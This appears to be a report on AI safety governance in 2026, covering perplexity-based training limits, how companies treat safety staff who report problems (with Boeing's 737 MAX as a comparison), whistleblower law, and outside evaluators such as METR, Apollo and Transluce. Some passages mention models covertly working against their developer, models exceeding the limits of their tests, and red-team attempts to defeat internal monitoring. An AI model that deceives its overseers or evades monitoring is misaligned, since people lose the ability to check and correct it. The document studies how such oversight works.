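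OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of automatic stop on 22 November. Developers would agree on common limits and not train models beyond them until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour. He wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If p is the probability that a model gave to each token that actually came next, then:

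log-perplexity = −(average of ln p)

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects important new abilities to appear at a score of about 0.68 to 0.70. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69.

Davidmanheim objects that a limit on the score per token would treat companies unequally, because they divide words into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, with a total score of 1.4 per word. If one uses 2 tokens per word and the other uses 2.5, they score 0.70 and 0.56 per token, and the lower score makes the second model seem far closer to the limit, or already past it. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so it would reach a simple per-token limit first. Measuring the score per character would remove this particular distortion.

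Developers could also game a limit on pre-training perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a very capable model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. They still consider a numerical limit harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, and think it would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing development.

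Altman backed the OpenAI chief scientist's proposal for industry limits on AI. But it doesn't specify the milestone that would lift a limit, how to measure that milestone or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Until developers agree on those points, each would have to decide for itself whether it had reached the limit and when it could continue.

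## Protecting staff who report bad results

An evaluator who has the right to refuse to sign off on a launch may still sign if the manager who wants the launch also writes the evaluator's performance review. Formal authority depends on the staff's willingness to use it, and a company can weaken that willingness without changing any rules.

### How a unit with authority falls silent

Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in fields such as consulting and finance for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). Thirty-four remembered at least one time they had felt unable to raise an important problem with a boss. Many feared looking like a troublemaker, and some expected that speaking up would change nothing. The sample was small and the study wasn't about AI, but it suggests that people often keep quiet even when no one has threatened them.

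AI developers pay many of their staff partly in shares, which are worth most if launches succeed. Suppose an evaluator holds shares worth $2 million, and postponing a launch would lower the company's value by 5 per cent. Reporting a flaw that delays the launch would then cost the evaluator $100,000. Shares also lose value after a disaster, so they give staff some reason to be careful, but the disaster may never happen and the loss from a delay is immediate. Staff who quit or lose their jobs usually also forfeit unvested shares, which they don't yet own outright.

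Some critics leave anyway. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about quality are often the first to go, which deprives the organisation of its strongest critics. Suppose that half the members of a 40-person unit are outspoken enough to press an unwelcome finding. If 30 per cent of them and 10 per cent of the others leave each year, about 7 outspoken members and 15 others remain after three years. Departures alone have reduced the outspoken share from a half to a third.

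New recruits can restore the balance, but they learn from the people already there. If a manager spends an hour questioning every bad result and accepts every good one at a glance, recruits will soon notice that the manager prefers good results.

### How Boeing's employees certify Boeing's aircraft

Boeing had a fierce commercial rival and employees who judged its products. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers. The FAA can't check every part itself, so it appoints some of the manufacturer's employees to check on its behalf. These delegates compare designs and test results with the FAA's rules and can refuse to approve them. The practice is nearly universal in aircraft manufacturing, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*.

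Delegated certification has advantages. A Boeing engineer knows the aircraft better than most outsiders could, and in 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that doing all the work itself would take the agency about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. But in 2009 the FAA had let Boeing itself run the system, so delegates who had dealt directly with FAA engineers now answered to Boeing managers. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw Boeing's roughly 1,500 delegates.

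In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its most popular airliner. The following July American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus aircraft. Boeing had been considering a new design, but within weeks it decided to put larger engines on the 737 instead, calling it the 737 MAX. It wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without training in a simulator, and promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training.

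The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. It relied on a single sensor each time it acted. In 2013 Boeing staff worried that calling MCAS a new function might lead to more certification work and training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as part of an existing system, and one of the delegates agreed.

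Boeing also knew from a 2012 simulator test that one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly. Federal guidelines assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing didn't pass the result to the FAA. Business Jet Traveler, summarising a congressional investigation, reports several cases in which delegates failed to disclose information that could have made the MAX safer. In 2016 one delegate raised concerns inside Boeing but didn't relay them to the FAA, and Boeing didn't change the design enough.

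A false sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and again on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published the investigation's findings in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), the report identified five main factors: production pressure, faulty assumptions about design and performance, a culture of concealment, the delegates' conflicted position, and Boeing's influence over the FAA. It also cited a 2016 Boeing survey, conducted while the company was certifying the MAX. Of the delegates who responded, 39 per cent had perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about what would happen to them if they reported it, so counting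 only formal complaints would have missed much of the problem.

The FAA's own engineers weren't on Boeing's payroll, but that didn't fully protect them either. The committee found that FAA managers had overruled their technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", in the words of Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, so it isn't neutral, but much of the evidence came from Boeing's own records. Boeing's engineers also made honest mistakes about how quickly pilots would react, so the delegates' silence wasn't the only cause of the crashes. Boeing responded that it had learned many hard lessons from its mistakes.

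### What the regulator has changed since

In December 2020 Congress passed a law that gave the FAA back some control over Boeing's delegates. The FAA must now approve each new delegate and assign advisers whom delegates can consult directly. It can also fine a company whose managers interfere with delegates' work. The law also created a panel of experts to examine how manufacturers treat their delegates.

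The panel reported in February 2024, after reading more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and interviewing more than 250 people. It found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the company on safety, and it found that some employees doubted they could report problems without retaliation. Boeing had reorganised the delegates' management, which the panel thought reduced the opportunities for interference, but managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that decide who is laid off first. Boeing replied that it had taken important steps and had more work to do.

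In January 2024, a month before the expert panel reported, a door plug blew out of the side of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX in flight. The FAA capped production at 38 aircraft a month and sent more inspectors into the factories. It had already taken over the final safety sign-off on each new MAX from Boeing in 2019. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing do the sign-off again in alternate weeks, and in October it raised the production cap to 42.

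Also in September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one case, a delegate had decided that a MAX didn't meet the standards, and a Boeing employee pressed the delegate to sign off on it anyway so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The pressure therefore continued years after two crashes, a new law and a reorganisation. But the delegate now had a legal right to resist it, and the regulator could punish the company.

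AI evaluators are in a weaker position than those delegates because no regulator appoints them or has to approve their work. If their managers ignore them, they can appeal to the board, resign, or take their complaint outside the company.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, departing OpenAI staff had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares that had already vested, as Vox reported in May of that year. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he said he had given up his equity to remain free to criticise the company. He later put the equity's value at about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

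Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause that let OpenAI take back former employees' vested shares. He said the company had never used it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI such powers. OpenAI removed the clause and released most former employees from their promises not to criticize the company. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that other OpenAI agreements had discouraged staff from reporting to the authorities.

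The agreements also affected people who never left. An evaluator deciding whether to push a finding could see that a bitter argument might end in losing their job, and that they might then have to choose between a fortune and the right to explain why they lost it.

### Departures over company policy

Several of the best-known departures of 2026 had little to do with how a company treated its safety unit. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, left in February over its advertising plans, according to Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026). Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind for more than two years, resigned in June because Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work.

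Turner objected that the contract didn't rule out autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Free Press Journal's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* reports that the contract describes the system as not intended for those purposes, but gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. About 600 of Google's nearly 195,000 employees (0.3 per cent) had signed a petition against classified work. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, later left over current military contracts rather than "speculative fears of an AI apocalypse", according to Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026).

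These disputes were about whom Google should sell to, and Google DeepMind could have excellent evaluators whichever side was right. But Turner's case also shows what can happen to dissent inside a company. He sent Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, a 25-page proposal with contract terms and ways to oversee military use. Turner writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, and that they never answered him after more junior colleagues reviewed it. A few weeks later, Turner learned from a Signal group late at night that Google had signed the deal.

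Google told Business Insider that it had been receptive to Turner's ideas, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*. It also said it remained committed to the view that AI shouldn't be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google may have seriously considered the proposal before rejecting it, but Turner had no way to know whether the company had considered it or ignored it.

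Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew far more attention, with more than 115 million views of his post about it. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing towards AI that improves itself. But he worked on pretraining, not in a safety unit, and had been at Anthropic for only four months. As Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*, he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would eventually lead it to cut corners.

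Coxon left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, so it is hard to argue that he wanted to raise the company's value. His timing also shows how much an employee may have to give up to choose when to leave. Anthropic had said it was taking steps to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger's public agreement with a critic is some evidence that Anthropic's staff can speak freely.

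### Departures over the treatment of safety work

When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he complained publicly that his unit couldn't get enough computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, was less specific when he left in February 2026. He wrote of being "within the organization, where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", and said he had seen the same thing in himself and in wider society. A reader can't tell from this whether a manager had ever blocked his team's work.

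David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years there. He had helped draft the company's safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next without the care he thought necessary, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He objected to releasing systems and then strengthening the safeguards when problems appeared.

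OpenAI replied that it doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It had done both that autumn. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* adds that the company said it was expanding its monitoring during training and its work with outside evaluators. The reply doesn't refute Robinson, since a company can stop in an emergency and still rush its ordinary launches. If someone could compare the drafts of his reports with what OpenAI published, that would be better evidence than either side's statement.

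According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, Robinson thought he should have stayed and fought for change, but that the pace inside OpenAI made this nearly impossible. He wants AI developers to learn from the redundancy and rigour of nuclear power and aviation. They should also learn from aviation's failures, which happened at Boeing despite detailed procedures and delegates who could refuse to sign.

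### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had argued inside the company for keeping models' written reasoning readable, because it helps people catch misbehaving models. Korbak had also been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

The dismissals followed a search for a leak. The Information, a news site, had reported on 1 September that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI suspected the three of giving secret model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and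 found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal. A week later, OpenAI fired them in simultaneous meetings.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are a normal security precaution |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and he removed company secrets from what he shared |
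| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access almost a year earlier, and reported opening a sensitive message by mistake |

All three researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three described. It insisted it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). A spokeswoman said the use of Signal wasn't the only reason and that the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself.

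Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the reasons were weak and probably a pretext, partly because OpenAI gave each researcher a different one. But the three researchers could have broken different rules, and an employer may keep its evidence private for legal reasons or to avoid revealing more secrets. OpenAI also had a legitimate interest in finding out who had leaked its designs. The public can't tell from the competing statements whether the company punished a breach of confidence or used it as an excuse to get rid of critics.

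The way OpenAI dismissed them could discourage reporting even if its reasons were good. The three say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled, so their colleagues can't know what to avoid. Korbak said former colleagues told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. He has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI could check with an anonymous survey like Boeing's, run by someone outside the company. The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to limit access for outside evaluators.

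OpenAI had already dismissed two researchers in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Both of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, had worked on Superalignment. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Safety staff are more at risk of dismissal over alleged leaks than most employees, because their work often requires them to discuss a company's models with people outside it. Clear rules about what they can share would help protect them. For example, when Anthropic agreed to let METR staff work inside the company, it told its employees to share information with the METR staff except in certain categories, such as model architectures.

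### Why counting departures isn't enough

In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Kokotajlo gave a rare estimate of the share of a safety group that had left. He estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on AGI safety and that about 16 remained, so nearly half had gone. If a broader definition counted 200 safety staff, the same 14 departures would be only 7 per cent.

People also leave jobs for ordinary reasons. If a unit of 200 loses 15 per cent of its staff each year, which wouldn't be unusual for a technology company, 30 people leave. If one in ten of them publishes a critical essay, the public will see three a year and may conclude that the unit is collapsing. The press rarely reports cases where an evaluator found a serious flaw and the company fixed it.

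Resignations are an ambiguous sign of how a company treats staff who report bad results. A year without any may mean that staff are content, or that they are waiting for their shares to vest. A high rate may reflect poor treatment, but it may also reflect differences in outlook between researchers and management. OpenAI's Sam Altman told The New Yorker that his "vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI safety work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. If that explains the departures, some researchers would have left even if the company had handled every test result well.

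A board can learn more by comparing the safety unit's yearly turnover with that of other technical teams. If 25 per cent of evaluators leave and only 12 per cent of product engineers do, someone independent should interview those who left and a random sample of those who stayed. The interviewer should ask about specific events, such as a manager's request to soften a result, because one well-documented example would be stronger evidence than a dozen general complaints about culture.

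### Protections inside the company

A separate reporting channel lets staff bypass a manager who doesn't want to hear bad news. American pilots have had one since 1976, when NASA began collecting confidential reports of near misses for the FAA. NASA removes the names, and the FAA normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports within ten days. The channel works partly because NASA doesn't employ the pilots or decide whether to punish them.

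An AI developer would find this harder to copy, because if only four people saw a test result, an anonymous report about it has four possible authors. In its October 2024 framework, Anthropic allowed anonymous reports to its Responsible Scaling Officer and promised a way to take complaints about that officer to the board. Access to the board is valuable, but staff must trust that the directors won't simply hand the complaint back to management.

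Pay is easier to change. After the financial crisis, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, recommended that banks pay risk staff independently of the businesses they oversee. A developer could similarly exclude launch dates and revenue from evaluators' bonuses, but evaluators who own shares would still gain from a successful launch. Paying them entirely in cash would remove that incentive, but they would miss the gains their colleagues get, and the company might struggle to recruit them. A compromise is to pay more in cash and let shares keep vesting for a fixed period after an evaluator leaves, so that evaluators don't have to stay silent to keep them.

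Written dissent works only if someone has to answer it. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee who disagrees with a technical decision can file a "differing professional opinion". The opinion goes to a panel of people who weren't involved in the decision, and the employee can suggest candidates for one of the seats. A senior official then gives a written decision, which the employee can appeal. Management can still refuse every time, but it has to give its reasons. If Google had promised to answer proposals like Turner's within 30 days, he would at least have known why it rejected his.

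None of this protects an evaluator from being dismissed for some other reason. A company could require a board committee to review any dismissal of safety staff before it takes effect, and give the employee written reasons. If OpenAI's evidence against the three researchers was strong, such a review would have helped the company too, because someone other than the researchers' managers could have confirmed the evidence. The committee would need its own lawyer and access to the full investigation, or it would see only what management chose to show it.

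### Whistleblower law in late 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, contains the most specific protection for AI workers in the United States. The European Union's general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader American bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025, but it has not become law.

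| | Who has protection | What they can report | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Act | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with power to investigate |
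| EU directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The company or the authorities, and the public in limited cases |
| Grassley's bill | Employees and contractors, including former ones | AI security weaknesses, breaches of federal law and serious dangers | Federal authorities, Congress or the company |

California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who reports a monthly update, and show the reports to their directors every quarter. The law strongly protects evaluators who can get their case to court, because once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and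 convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

Many of the people in the 2026 cases would have gained little from the Act. Coxon trained models, so he probably fell outside the definition of a protected employee, and the Act doesn't protect a post to the general public. Turner's objection to a military contract wasn't a report of a catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act. Korbak, Balesni and Wang were much closer to the people the law was written for, and their warnings to managers might qualify. But the Act doesn't list METR or Redwood Research among those whom staff can tell. The three would also have to show that they reasonably believed models whose reasoning people can't read pose a specific and substantial danger, and a court might consider that danger too general.

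The EU directive covers more people and requires companies to acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. It is of little use to most staff at the leading American developers because they work outside Europe.

A legal right also doesn't prevent retaliation. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies for *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Of the employees who blew the whistle under their own names, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Most of these cases predate stronger financial whistleblower laws, but an evaluator who sues may still spend years in court and find that no rival wants to hire them.

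California's protection might also shrink. According to Wiblin, Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill that would stop states from requiring developers to publish safety plans or report incidents. Anthropic has said it will rewrite that part. If Congress removed those duties, an evaluator in California could no longer claim protection for reporting a violation of them, and would have to show a catastrophic danger instead.

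## Outside evaluators and who pays them

Outside evaluators avoid some of the pressures on internal staff. A developer can't dismiss them, and they have no bonus tied to the launch and no manager waiting for the product. But the developer can still refuse them access, narrow their questions or pick somebody else next time.

### What an outsider adds and what it lacks

Outside evaluators can check a developer's tests or run different ones. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body set up by leading developers, calls the first a confirmatory assessment and the second a robustness assessment. Running different tests is more useful for finding flaws that every internal team has missed.

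METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI can't take back because anyone can download it, and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine and explained why it rejected the others. METR had marked six as highly urgent, and it believes OpenAI at least partly dealt with all of them. One, about a biology test that had overestimated performance, led to a rerun of every model on a corrected version. This is good evidence that METR influenced OpenAI's testing methods, because readers can trace particular changes to particular requests, but it doesn't show that METR influenced whether the model was released.

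Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Evaluators also can't tell from a finished model whether the developer monitors all its agents. Apollo proposes embedded evaluators, who are employed by an outside organisation but work inside a developer with access to internal models, data or staff. Apollo has an interest in this proposal because it hopes to supply the evaluators, but OpenAI's own timeline supports Apollo's argument.

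An outsider usually doesn't know which log to open or which engineer to ask. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face incident had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Outside evaluators can also create risks. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the intended limits of their tests. METR's *Updates* (2026) lists two security incidents this year. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, expects tighter security to make access harder for outside evaluators, who already face significant limits. Developers therefore have good reasons to restrict access, which they could also use as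 excuses.

### Five terms of an engagement

To judge an outside evaluation, we need to know who chose the evaluator, who pays it, what it may see, whom it may talk to, and who controls publication.

Evaluators may be afraid to report bad news if the developer chooses and pays them, and they may not find any if they lack access to its systems and staff. A single bad term in the agreement can undo the benefit of the others. For example, even if a charity pays for an evaluator who can read all the code and interview anyone, a developer that can veto the report can still keep the findings from the public.

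### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who chooses and pays evaluators comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Many factories there had to send the state regulator a yearly pollution audit by an auditor they chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports an experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the regulator. They randomly assigned 473 factories to either keep this system or switch to a new one.

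Under the new system, a lottery assigned an auditor to each factory, and a central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the repeat checks.

Auditors in the old system reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59 per cent did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding auditors who were more honest.

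The factories also cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, enough to move a typical factory from the median to roughly the 42nd percentile of emissions. The largest reductions came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report.

The experiment introduced most of the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Honest reports also needed a regulator willing to act on them. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four economists, describes a related experiment in which some factories received about twice as many government inspections. Inspectors found more violations, but average emissions hardly fell. The regulator saved its heavy penalties for extreme polluters, which the extra inspections rarely found.

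### Which parts would work for AI

Payment from a central pool would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could contribute in proportion to their revenue, and an independent board could use the money to hire evaluators. A company would then pay the same amount whether or not it liked the findings. Governments can get a similar result by employing evaluators themselves, as Britain does at its AI Security Institute.

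Assigning evaluators by lottery requires a pool of interchangeable evaluators, but AI has only a handful of qualified groups, and their skills differ. A random draw could assign a specialist in models' internal calculations to judge a monitoring system, which would make little sense. But a lottery could decide which training runs, alerts or transcripts the evaluator examines, so that the developer can't steer the evaluator towards ones without problems.

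Repeat checks work for pollution because soot can be weighed, and two competent technicians who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers. Some safeguards can be measured this way too. Suppose one evaluator reports that a filter blocked 190 of 200 standard attacks (95 per cent), and a second runs the same attacks on the same version and finds that it blocks only 150 (75 per cent). Chance would typically produce a difference of about 3 percentage points, so one of the two has probably made a mistake or misreported the result. Evaluators could also recheck what share of agents' actions a company records, or how quickly staff responded to a sample of alerts.

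Nothing comparable exists for judging whether a model would deceive its developer in an untested situation. Two good evaluators may honestly disagree about it. If the fund paid them more for agreeing, they would have reason to use the same methods and would then miss the same things. Bonuses therefore suit only the checks that can be counted, as with internal staff.

Gujarat also had a legal limit for each pollutant, but AI developers write most of their own capability thresholds. An evaluator can therefore report honestly that a model meets a standard that is too weak.

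### METR's work with four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR tied the assessment to that period rather than to a product release, which removed the usual pressure to finish before a launch.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the unedited text a model writes while working through a problem). Each also shared confidential information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what confidential information METR could disclose. The companies saw a draft of the joint public report a week before publication, but none had the right to approve it. That was an improvement on earlier agreements, which required METR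 to submit certain reports for approval.

METR was unusually frank about the remaining weaknesses. Until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could withdraw without public notice. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and set a fairly high bar for contesting them. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR attributes some of these choices to its need for good working relationships with developers.

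Because companies can withdraw without public notice, the published results could, over time, understate how common serious problems are. Suppose ten companies take part in such assessments and three have serious problems. If two of those three withdraw, the public sees one problem among eight companies instead of three among ten. METR could largely prevent this by announcing the participants on the first day and reporting who left.

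### METR's reviews and embedded work at Anthropic

METR also reviews risk reports that Anthropic has written about its own models. It published four such reviews in 2026, in March, May, October and November. Judging whether Anthropic's argument holds up takes less work than a fresh investigation, but a reviewer who starts from the company's argument may also adopt its categories of risk.

The reviews are also rather late. On 20 October and 5 November, METR published its comments on two sections of Anthropic's August report. Unless Anthropic had seen the comments earlier, they could not have improved the decisions it made in August, though they could still improve its next report.

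Working inside Anthropic gives METR a chance to find things that Anthropic didn't write down. By March, one METR employee had spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. METR credits an Anthropic employee with initiating the project. In September, Anthropic publicly pledged to accept embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Anthropic's employees may tell METR anything outside a few excluded categories.

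TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* traces the idea of embedded evaluators to Anthropic but says OpenAI was apparently the first to act on it. That is doubtful because METR spent three weeks at Anthropic, though OpenAI's programme covers more organisations.

### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines details from the announcement and the evaluators.

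| Evaluator | What it will examine | Important limit | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI selects the employees it may interview | Two reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential details |
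| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks with a small number of models | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience | Some findings as the work proceeds |

OpenAI chose all four organisations. It must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such screening is normal for people who will handle valuable secrets. The arrangement would be more reassuring if OpenAI had to explain each rejection to someone outside the company.

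Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the clearest payment terms. The nonprofit and its staff accept no money for the pilot, while OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and desks. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but its position is still more awkward than Transluce's because an evaluator has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with a client that might buy it. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work, which may still make models safer.

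Apollo has six researchers at OpenAI for four months. They will see relevant training code and data, and can question versions of a model saved during training. OpenAI may withhold information if providing it is technically impossible or would threaten security or reveal intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold something merely because it looks bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot. It will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, a record that most internal safety units lack.

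Conversations with staff are more restricted. Apollo can suggest people to interview, but if an employee outside the approved group approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. Apollo also can't publish what an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee therefore couldn't warn Apollo about a manager without the company knowing. These rules protect Apollo from publishing office gossip, but they will also discourage some true reports.

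Both Apollo and Transluce have the right to explain publicly how redactions limited their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right essential to the pilot. Such explanations help readers judge how much to trust a report, although they don't supply the missing evidence.

Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes there too. This gives the committee a source of information other than company leadership. If the committee ignored what Transluce told it, people outside OpenAI might not find out.

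### The promise of "employee-like access"

On 12 September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Critics argue that the November terms fall far short of that promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the evaluators appeared able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

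Transluce agrees that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones also objects that OpenAI set different terms for each organisation. Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the evaluators' own announcements support the magazine's main criticisms.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson added that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and can obtain official statements about things they learn informally.

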